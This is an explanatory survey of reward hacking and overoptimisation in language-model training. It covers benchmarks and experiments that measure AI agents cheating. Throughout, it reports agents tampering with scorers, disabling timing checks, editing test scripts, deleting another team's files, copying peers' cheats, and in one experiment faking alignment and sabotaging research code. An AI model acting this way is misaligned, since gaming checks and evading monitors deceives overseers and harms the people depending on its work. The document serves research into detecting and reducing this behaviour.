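Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty made training settle at a shorter distance. At any given distance, the penalty raised the specified score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Their learning algorithm also limited how much the policy could change in each update, and this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the penalty did, for reasons they could not explain.

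Early stopping helps if it happens before true performance peaks, but the specified score does not show when that is. A limit on KL divergence also guarantees little by itself. Wahi notes that if a score's errors lie within a range of width M, optimisation can increase the average error by at most M√(KL/2). The increase can never exceed M anyway, so the bound is informative only when the KL divergence is below 2, which for best-of-n selection means n is at most 19.

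### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons of answers. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's original probability, π₀(y), by a factor proportional to e^(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward r gives

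r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt.

Every policy therefore has an implied reward. DPO adjusts the policy so that this reward predicts which of two answers people preferred. The constant in the reward cancels when the two answers are compared.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms such as DPO. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, the models' win rate rose and then fell. When β allowed a large divergence, the best results often came after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

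The smallest model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately, while the largest showed little or none under IPO, one of the three methods. This is consistent with the earlier result on policy size. The policy here is also its own reward model, so a larger one should overoptimise less, just as larger separate reward models led to less overoptimisation.

The earlier formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well. The similar curves may have a different cause, because these methods never use a reward model to score new answers. The training loss depends only on answers in the dataset. During training, both the preferred and the rejected answers often become less likely, so probability must move to answers that nobody compared. Among models of the same size, the accuracy with which the implied reward predicted people's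 preferences had no clear relation to the quality of the summaries.

### Selecting answers after training

When a reward model is used just to select among an already trained model's answers, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* predicts the same four patterns as for the boat plans: true value rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

To locate a peak from a sample of true scores, developers first rank the answers by specified score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has percentile u with probability density nu^(n−1). If v(u) is the average true value of answers at that percentile, the expected true value is

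∫ v(u) · nu^(n−1) du, from 0 to 1.

Suppose v(u) = u − u²⁰, so true value rises with the score up to about the 85th percentile and then falls to 0 at the top. The integral is 19n/((n + 1)(n + 20)). It is 0.45 for a single answer, peaks at 0.63 when n is 4 or 5, and falls to 0.16 when n = 100.

The paper's theorem, that there is at most one turning point, is too general because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose answers are good only if they score in the bottom 30% or between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The chance that selection returns a good answer is 39% for n = 1, 26% for n = 2, 71% for n = 25 and under 1% for n = 500, so the curve has two turning points. For best-of-n, the theorem holds if v changes direction at most once. Otherwise, a developer who stops increasing n at the first decline may miss a higher peak.

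In the paper's main experiment, a small language model wrote 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A larger reward model provided the true scores, and the researchers trained reward models with 44 million parameters on its preferences, adding noise to a quarter of the labels in some runs. They first selected the answer that the small reward model scored highest out of n. In some runs, true value rose and then fell as n increased, so the right n gave the peak value. The researchers also tried choosing each answer with probability proportional to e^(λ·score) instead of taking the highest. With the right λ, this reached the peak value and avoided the later decline. When the small reward model disagreed with the larger one throughout, it was best not to select answers by score at all.

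### Rewards from AI judges and tests

Developers often replace the reward model with an automatic checker or an AI judge. How much a policy can hack the reward then depends on what the check covers. *Countdown-Code* (2026) observes that in mathematics, matching the final answer is nearly the same as the true objective. Wang and colleagues object that such a check also rewards a correct guess with invented reasoning, which matters if the designers want sound reasoning as well as right answers.

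When an AI judge has no reference answer, a model can hack even the judge's grading of final answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write several answers to school mathematics problems and judge them itself, then trained it to make accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

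Zhou isolated the cause with a control experiment that rewarded agreement with the reference answer instead. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. The wrong answers also passed judges not used in training. A model more than three times as large accepted 57% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. Rewarding an answer only when three judges from different developers all accepted it did not prevent the problem. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

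The size of the effect depends on how often the policy is wrong, because the gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou had suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 9 points. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The share was still 72% when the judge was merely told to recompute the answer. Writing down an answer first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. In a coding test, it made a weak judge's results slightly worse.

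Weak tests did much less harm in Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons and repeated the training with five random seeds.

The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. Both models still improved, and on new tasks the model trained on the weaker tests scored only 0.2 points lower than the model trained on the stronger ones. The statistical upper limit on this difference was 0.75 points. The untrained model already made the errors that the weaker tests missed, and these errors did not become more common during 400 training steps. This suggests that training rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the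 model to look for gaps in the tests. The result held in two other model families, but all the models were small and the training was short.

The opportunities for hacking differed greatly between the two experiments. Before training, Zhou's judge accepted about 65% of wrong answers, and the policy could make many of the rest convincing, while the coding tests accepted particular wrong programs on particular tasks. Accuracy stayed flat in one experiment and improved in the other, so neither produced the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues saw.

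A checker's overall error rate also poorly predicts the damage from reward hacking. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which features of the request mattered to each decision, so they could measure the true score of the explanations exactly. The true score was 0.73 before training.

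| What the checker rewarded | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Citing the features that mattered, and no others | 0.87 |
| The same, but without distinguishing some related features | 0.83 |
| Stating the right decision, whatever the explanation | 0.71 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.67 |

In the last row, the specified score reached 0.94 because the checker did not penalise irrelevant features. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three were enough. Before training, the researchers had tested how often each checker scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. The rate was 21% for this checker and 50% for the one that rewarded only the decision. The second checker had more errors but did less harm, because it soon gave every answer full marks and its scores no longer guided learning.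 In repeat runs with other models and settings, rewarding explanations merely for citing sufficient features always did some harm, but the amount varied widely.

### What a stand-in for the true objective can establish

If two training runs differ only in the specified reward, comparing them can show that optimising that reward caused the stand-in for the true objective to fall or stop rising. Measuring the stand-in costs far less than paying human judges, so researchers can also track it throughout training.

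The experiments cannot show that people would agree with the gold reward model that stands in for them. Gao and colleagues point out that their results do not capture mismatches between labels and human intent, such as when labellers choose an answer that only appears to meet their wishes. An answer that the gold model wrongly scores highly counts as a real improvement. The gold model and the smaller reward models also both came from the GPT-3 family, so they may have shared errors that hid some of the overoptimisation.

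The choice of stand-in can reverse the result. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one of their medical policies with a stronger AI judge, which scored answers against a written list of criteria. Three models more capable than the judge then compared the trained policy with the original. They preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78% when they judged overall quality without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the criteria's weight was for including something, and only 9% was for accuracy or leaving something out.

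Larger test sets can also be wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a program had earned a reward from the weak tests but failed the extra ones, and could verify a real bug in only about 48% of them. Checking the final answer is more reliable for school mathematics, where the answer is a whole number, but it does not assess the explanation.

### Changing weights, selections or prompts

Engineers can optimise the same imperfect score by training a model's weights, selecting among its answers, or rewriting its prompt. Wahi compares these methods in an exact calculation with five possible outputs. The base policy has an average true value of 0.31. One flawed score is too high for two rare, poor outputs, and another is too high for the most common output, which is worthless. Simple formulas represent weight training and prompt changes. The table gives true values for each method.

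| Method | Score overrates rare outputs: peak | Same score: strongest optimisation | Score overrates the common output: strongest optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt changes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With the first score, the limited set of prompts protected the true value because it could not concentrate entirely on the rare outputs. With the second, a small change was enough to favour the bad output, so the limit on prompts gave almost no protection. The ranking of methods therefore depends on where the score is wrong. But these formulas cannot show how real training or real prompts behave.

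In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on a language model. They reconstructed 32 real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. A 30-billion-parameter model wrote plans for scoring well under these rules, without being told to look for loopholes, and another model simulated the results. Each method could sample the same number of plans.

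| Method | Known loopholes found | Share of the method's plans that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 91% |
| Best-of-n selection | 54% | 84% |
| Evolutionary prompt search | 53% | 79% |
| Repeated prompting | 43% | 79% |

Repeated prompting is the most informative comparison with reinforcement learning. Whenever either method found a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it to the next prompt, but only reinforcement learning also updated the weights. Its advantage of 18 percentage points suggests that these updates helped it find further loopholes. Both methods produced the same number of plans, but reinforcement learning used more compute because it had to update the weights. The researchers counted the loopholes each method found but did not measure how much true value it lost.

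Prompt optimisation can find a hack with far fewer samples than reinforcement learning when the hack is easy to describe. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had one language model rewrite another's prompt on three tasks with flawed rewards. One task rewarded agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI. The rewritten prompts generally increased hacking and lowered the true reward. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model before its reward levelled off. However, the researchers deliberately chose hacks that a model could carry out without step-by-step reasoning, and a short instruction is well suited to producing these.

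## Tests of current AI models for reward hacking

Gao and colleagues trained their own policies, so they knew which reward each one had learned from. People who test a commercial model usually don't know what rewards its developer used. They give the finished model tasks that it can pass by cheating and count how often it cheats.

### Gray Swan's tracker

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents (language models that can run commands and edit files) cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It scores each of 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data.

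*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. If the specified reward were the amount of free space, this would be a good policy. It fails only because someone loses a file they need, much as the box-moving robot fails by breaking the vase.

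| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

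The average weights every scenario equally, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as Claude Fable 5.2. A model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario would get the same score but would require different precautions.

Running 25 scenarios five times each gives 125 runs, so one cheat would be a rate of 0.8%. Some of the published rates are not multiples of 0.8%, so a few scenarios probably have several variants. Even so, Astra may have cheated in only one or a few runs. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the best models is uncertain. The gap between those models and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

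Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written conflict-of-interest policy and publishes the results for each model and environment, but outsiders cannot rerun scenarios they haven't seen.

### Earlier measurements

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is the best-known earlier study. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 two sets of tasks in software development and AI research. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on the first set, HCAST, and more than 43 times as often on the second, RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. For example, when asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that disabled the timing check and found the answer the scorer had already calculated.

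METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring function there, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try. RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the software that connected the model to its tools was different. The same model can have a cheating rate below 1% or near 30%, depending on the tasks.

METR's staff found the cheating on RE-Bench by examining runs with suspiciously high scores. HCAST scores have a maximum, so a successful cheat can score the same as an honest success. For HCAST, the staff therefore had another AI model flag suspicious runs, which they then reviewed. They compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search for high scores found three cases of cheating and the AI monitor found four, with two in common. If the methods missed cases independently, the total would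 be about 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found together. But both methods could miss a subtle cheat that earned an ordinary score, and METR thinks its figures may be significant underestimates.

METR also hired people to do its tasks and paid them more for higher scores. It knows of only one case in which a person cheated the way the models did.

Testers can measure cheating without judging each run if they use tasks that a model can't pass honestly. In October 2025, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini released ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might require a function to round 2.5 up to 3, while a test expects 2. A program that follows the instructions fails, so a model's cheating rate is the share of tasks it passes.

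This method is inexpensive to run and needs no judge, but it has two weaknesses. A model might reasonably suppose the test is right and the instructions contain a mistake, so a pass shows cheating only if the model knows that the instructions take precedence. Also, because honest work always fails the test, the pass rate doesn't indicate how often the model would cheat on a task it could solve.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tests for cheating on ordinary programming tasks. It gives an agent a problem and a folder containing some of the test cases. The agent can cheat by copying the expected answers into its program, making the program read them from the file, or editing the script that runs the tests. The researchers hold back 30% of the test cases, up to 10, without telling the agent. A program that contains only the visible answers will usually fail the hidden cases, but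 a genuine attempt with a bug may fail them too, so the researchers also use AI judges and look for edits to the test files.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in a well-known set of command-line and coding tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. The benchmark therefore doesn't need a judge, but it could miss an agent that finds a loophole nobody planted.

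More recent tests still found frequent cheating. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode in METR's tests of February and March 2026. In MirrorCode, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code (METR, *June 2026 progress report*, 2026). In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR did not consider the resulting scores a robust measure of the model's abilities.

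In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five models on cybersecurity tasks that require finding a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action outside the task's scope or against its rules as a shortcut to the goal. An AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions and flagged attempts to cheat. AISI checked the monitor against cases that staff had identified by hand, but treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still have missed some attempts.

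The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) lists how often five models tried to cheat: GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview probably is not.

All three OpenAI models cheated more often than the two Anthropic models in AISI's test, but the latest OpenAI models have the lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's tracker. These results don't conflict, because the models and tasks were different. For the same reason, we can't measure progress by comparing METR's 2025 rates with Gray Swan's. Comparisons within the tracker are more reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model had a rate below 20%, compared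 with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Flash models are a cheaper line.

### Conditions that raise or lower the rate

METR tested whether instructions would stop o3 from cheating on a task where it usually cheated. With the original prompt, o3 described a plan to cheat in 16 of 20 attempts. It described one in 19 attempts when asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, in 16 when told not to cheat, and in 14 when told not to reward hack. With 20 attempts for each prompt, these differences are too small to show that any instruction helped.

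Instructions not to cheat worked better a year later. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with each of three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. When Kouremetis told them not to cheat, and in the strictest version listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, their propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the computers that ran the test. Four models cheated more when warned, but each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so cheating in one more run raised its rate by more than 4 points.

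The unprompted runs also show how much published cheating rates can depend on the audit. About 15% of these runs were passes obtained by cheating (41.5% minus 26.1%). Kouremetis notes that NIST had found cheating in just 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a collection of similar tasks. The models and conditions differed, so missed cheating does not explain the whole gap. NIST had reviewed logs collected for other purposes and warned that its figures represent what its tool detected, not absolute claims about any model.

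Other agents can affect reward hacking even more than instructions do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents shared a record of their submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

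Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Even on a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

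A test that runs each agent alone could therefore seriously underestimate cheating in a team. Task difficulty also affects cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks where an agent could skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby data or tamper with the functions that evaluated it. At least one model never cheated on the standard tasks, but Rogero reports that such models may start cheating on harder versions.

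### Experiments that change the training

Developers' own experiments are better evidence of what causes cheating than outside tests of commercial models, because outside testers can't alter the training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) describes an experiment by researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research. They took a pretrained model, taught it about ways to cheat, and trained it by reinforcement learning on some of the coding tasks that Anthropic used to train its real models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage the code for the research project itself, although the researchers had not rewarded any of these behaviors.

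The researchers then changed the instructions during training. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that models encouraged to cheat showed the least of this wider misbehaviour and models warned against cheating showed the most. The proposed explanation is that a model that treats cheating as permitted doesn't learn to associate it with deception and sabotage. Telling a model that cheating is allowed is called inoculation prompting, and it is meant to limit the side effects of cheating, not how often models cheat. Anthropic uses it when training Claude in case some cheating goes undetected.

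In August 2026, Anthropic trained a reward-seeking model to see how badly it would behave without human intervention (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*). According to follow-up work in October, the model carried out cyberattacks on its own and got around an AI judge by acting on its surroundings instead of persuading the judge.

In their October study, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) try to stop the cheating itself. Developers often have a monitor check each attempt during training and subtract reward when it detects a cheat. This discourages cheats that the monitor can recognise, but the others still earn reward, so a model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The researchers instead store what the model learns from a detected cheat in a separate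 set of weights, called an adapter. When the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the adapter, which they remove after training.

In their experiments, removing the adapter could prevent even cheats the monitors had missed, while the model kept what it had learned about doing the task properly. This may be because detected and undetected cheats rely on similar tendencies, so most of what the model learns about cheating ends up in the adapter. The researchers used only small models and simple monitors, so it is too early to expect the same benefit in a frontier model.

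METR also recommends using the monitor to find loopholes and then repairing the scoring function. This changes R̂ so that exploiting them no longer scores well. A penalty from a monitor also changes R̂, but only for the cheats that the monitor detects.

### What a cheating rate measures

A tester has to define the true objective, usually as a rule about what the task's designer intended. Different rules give different rates of reward hacking. AISI counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed, while Kouremetis's 37.1% is the share of successful runs that involved cheating. METR found that o3 often tried to read the answers to a programming contest from a file that did not exist. It counted these runs as cheating because o3 had probably learned the habit from cheating in training, but conceded that looking for absent answers might not be cheating. METR also left one task out of its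 figures because it could not tell whether models had broken a rule to score higher or had forgotten it.

The rate of reward hacking also does not show which policy is optimal. A test samples the behaviour of a policy that the developer has already trained. As METR points out, the model earns no reward for its score on the test, so the test does not optimise the policy. If deleting another team's file earns full marks, deleting it is a best policy for that scoring rule, whether agents do it in 60% of runs or in none.

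Further optimisation can turn a low rate of cheating into a high one. Suppose an engineer runs GPT-6.2 Astra 100 times on a task and keeps the run with the highest score. If each run has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one run cheats is 1 − 0.992^100, or 55%. If only cheating can earn the top score, the engineer has the same 55% chance of keeping a run that cheated. At a rate of 4.1%, 17 runs are enough to raise that chance above 50%. If a model's cheating were confined to one or two scenarios, these figures would be too high for most tasks and too low for those scenarios.

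### Why a model's rate might be low

All the models on Gray Swan's tracker face the same loopholes, so the loopholes can't explain why one model cheats in 0.8% of runs and another in 62.8%. Capability doesn't explain the difference well either. AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating among its five models, and concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially influence cheating. In the studies Rogero reviews, more capable models cheated more on ImpossibleBench, except for the Claude models, but less on SpecBench, a test with long coding tasks.

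If training explains a model's low rate of cheating, the developer may have used rewards with fewer loopholes, so that cheating was rarely rewarded and the model never learned to look for chances to do it. Or the developer may have penalised known kinds of cheating. Either could make the model exploit familiar loopholes less often, but a model trained mainly against known cheats should exploit unfamiliar loopholes more often than familiar ones. Developers can't train directly on test scenarios that are kept private, but they can still train on similar tasks of their own.

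*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows why this distinction matters, although its experiments involved fictional ethical dilemmas, not reward hacking. Training older Claude models on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. A similar comparison for reward hacking would need one set of loopholes that resembles the training tasks and another that the developer had not anticipated. Efroni's benchmark makes a similar comparison between prompts that reveal different amounts about the loophole.

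A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. METR found some evidence on this when it said in a prompt that researchers would use o3's program to study Alzheimer's disease and asked o3 not to take shortcuts. The model still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts, so the apparent stakes did not make it much more honest. But METR thinks o3 could probably tell the story was contrived, and a model that cheats openly in a test is not one we would suspect of hiding its behaviour.

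Records of real use avoid this problem. According to Rogero, the research group Transluce analysed real coding sessions and found high rates of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. However, researchers would need to compare the same model on the same kind of task inside and outside a test to find out whether recognising a test changes its behaviour.

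A contributor to the online discussion *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that a model that never cheats in training or tests might be robustly honest, or might cheat only in other circumstances. The contributor argues that unpredictable inspections could deter a model that cheats selectively, because it could not predict when cheating would go undetected. This works only if inspectors catch most attempts. AISI could not rely on the models to report their own cheating, and the models' written reasoning often did not mention it.

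The published rates can separate differences between models from differences between tasks, but they don't show why a particular model's rate is low. Its training may have used better rewards or targeted known cheats, or the model may have recognized the test. MacDiarmid and colleagues could look more closely because they controlled the training. After they gave their cheating model standard safety training with chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

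## Whether training produces the optimal policy

The condition argmax J(R̂) ≠ argmax J(R*) concerns what a perfect optimiser would do, and no training process optimises perfectly. Some critics go further and argue that a system trained on rewards need not try to collect them at all. If so, developers who calculate the best policy for a flawed reward may learn little about the policy that training will produce.

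### Reward as reinforcement

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the best-known version of this argument. On this view, a high reward only makes similar actions more likely in similar situations. Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button causes these adjustments, but it has never earned a reward by acting on that knowledge, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. A robot that cared about tidying might avoid the button, because pressing it would change what the robot cares about.

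Turner calls a system a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. He argues that selecting for high reward need not produce such systems, since evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans did not come to pursue that above all else. Training also selects equally for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, a system that heads for red objects gets as much reward as one that pursues reward.

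Some learning algorithms provably converge to the optimal policy, but only under conditions such as trying every action again and again. Turner points out that a real system that tried everything even once would soon destroy itself, so these guarantees don't apply to real systems.

### An exploit the boat never tries

A simple *policy-gradient* method, the kind of training that Turner's argument addresses, shows how this works. Suppose the boat chooses one of three plans at the start of each run: finish, circle forever or return to harbour. The policy stores a number θ for each plan and chooses the plan with probability proportional to e^θ. If the boat tries plan a and earns a return of G, while its average return is J, training makes these changes:

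θ for plan a rises by η(G − J)(1 − π(a))

θ for every other plan b falls by η(G − J)π(b)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Only the second line adjusts a plan that the boat did not try, and that adjustment depends on how well the plan it did try performed, not on what the untried plan would have earned.

With γ = 0.9, finishing earns 10 specified points, circling 20 and returning to harbour 0. Suppose the boat at first finishes in 20% of runs, circles in one run in a million and otherwise returns to harbour, so J is about 2. If η is 0.1, one run in which the boat finishes raises θ for finishing by 0.64 and lowers θ for harbour by 0.64. The chance of finishing rises from 20% to 47%, while θ for circling changes by less than a millionth.

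By the time the boat finishes in 99% of runs, its chance of circling is about one in four million. The chance that it circles at least once in the next 100,000 runs is below 3%. If it did circle once, that one run would raise the chance of circling only to about one in 540,000. The designers would almost certainly get the policy they want, even though circling earns twice as many points under the specified reward.

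They would be much less safe if the starting policy had made the boat circle in 1% of runs. The boat would then probably circle again within a few thousand runs, and each success would make the next more likely.

### Replies to the objection

Reward hacking can occur even if training never finds the best policy for the specified reward. Training only has to reach a policy that scores higher than the current one and is worse for the designers, as when the boat with γ = 0.7 switches from going to the harbour to circling. If training has reinforced circling, the boat will circle even if getting points is not its goal.

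Turner accepts this in a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. The essay distinguishes specification gaming, which is common in language models, from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, which Turner considers unproven. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against a strong tendency to tamper in that model, but a system could choose actions for their reward without tampering.

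More training and wider search also make a system more likely to find rare exploits. A boat with a fixed one-in-a-million chance of circling in each run has a 10% chance of circling at least once in 100,000 runs, and over 99.99% in 10 million. In the earlier example the chance per run fell during training, but engineers often add randomness to stop a policy from settling too soon, and this helps the system discover exploits as well as good behaviour. If the boat picked a plan at random in 1% of runs, it would circle about once every 300 runs, however unlikely its own policy made circling.

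A system that understands how it earns reward may find a hack without first stumbling on it. An agent that could read the boat race's scoring rules could calculate that circling earns more than finishing, and might circle on its first run. Turner later limited the 2022 argument to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which learn from the results of actions without using a world model to predict them. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that a broad range of algorithms do have reward as their target.

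In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected even to the policy-gradient version. He argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to score better by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first strategy. This requires no rare event, because the two strategies earn different amounts throughout training unless the reward matches the task perfectly. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes replied that other features of training could outweigh a slight advantage in reward. The disagreement is therefore partly about how large and how common these differences in reward are, which experiments can measure.

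Turner has withdrawn one of the original arguments, that a system could not learn to seek reward early in training because it would not yet know what reward was. Language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In the later essay, Turner considers reward optimisers more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce them.

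### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses how a wrong reward affects policy-gradient training from start to finish, not just which policy is best at the end. In its simplest setting, θ for each output y changes at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − J),

where r(y) is the output's specified reward. This is the boat's update averaged over everything it might try. An output gains ground quickly only if the policy already produces it fairly often and it scores well above the current average. The same error in a reward can therefore matter a great deal for one starting policy and hardly at all for another.

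An error in the specified reward is harmful if, for example, a bad output gets a higher reward than the best one and the policy produces the bad output often enough to learn it. The boat that circles in 1% of runs at the start of training is such a case.

The same error can be harmless if the bad output is rare enough at the start. The paper proves that training on the wrong reward then stays close to training on the true reward for a given length of time, even if every output contributes to every update. Longer training requires the bad output to start out rarer. In the simplest setting, each extra unit of training time divides the highest starting probability the theorem allows by about 22,000.

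The helpful case involves an output of middling quality. In one of the paper's simulations, the best output has a true reward of 1, a middling one 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose the policy at first produces the best output 1% of the time and the middling one 20% of the time, so J is −0.62. θ rises at a rate of 0.016 for the best output and 0.284 for the middling one, almost 18 times as fast. The policy soon produces the middling output almost every time, and J approaches 0.8. The best output still scores 0.2 above the average, but the policy produces it so rarely that learning stalls.

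If a faulty reward gives the middling output −1, J starts at −0.98, θ for the middling output falls slightly, and the policy moves straight towards the best output. It gets there sooner than it would under the true reward. The paper proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

For the boat with γ = 0.9, finishing the race earns a middling return under the specified reward. Slow training progress helps the designers when the reward is wrong, though it would be frustrating if the reward were correct.

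The proofs assume a simplified policy, exact averages instead of samples, and a single prompt, but the researchers also found stalling in a real language model. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half marks for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. In some other cases, half marks worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

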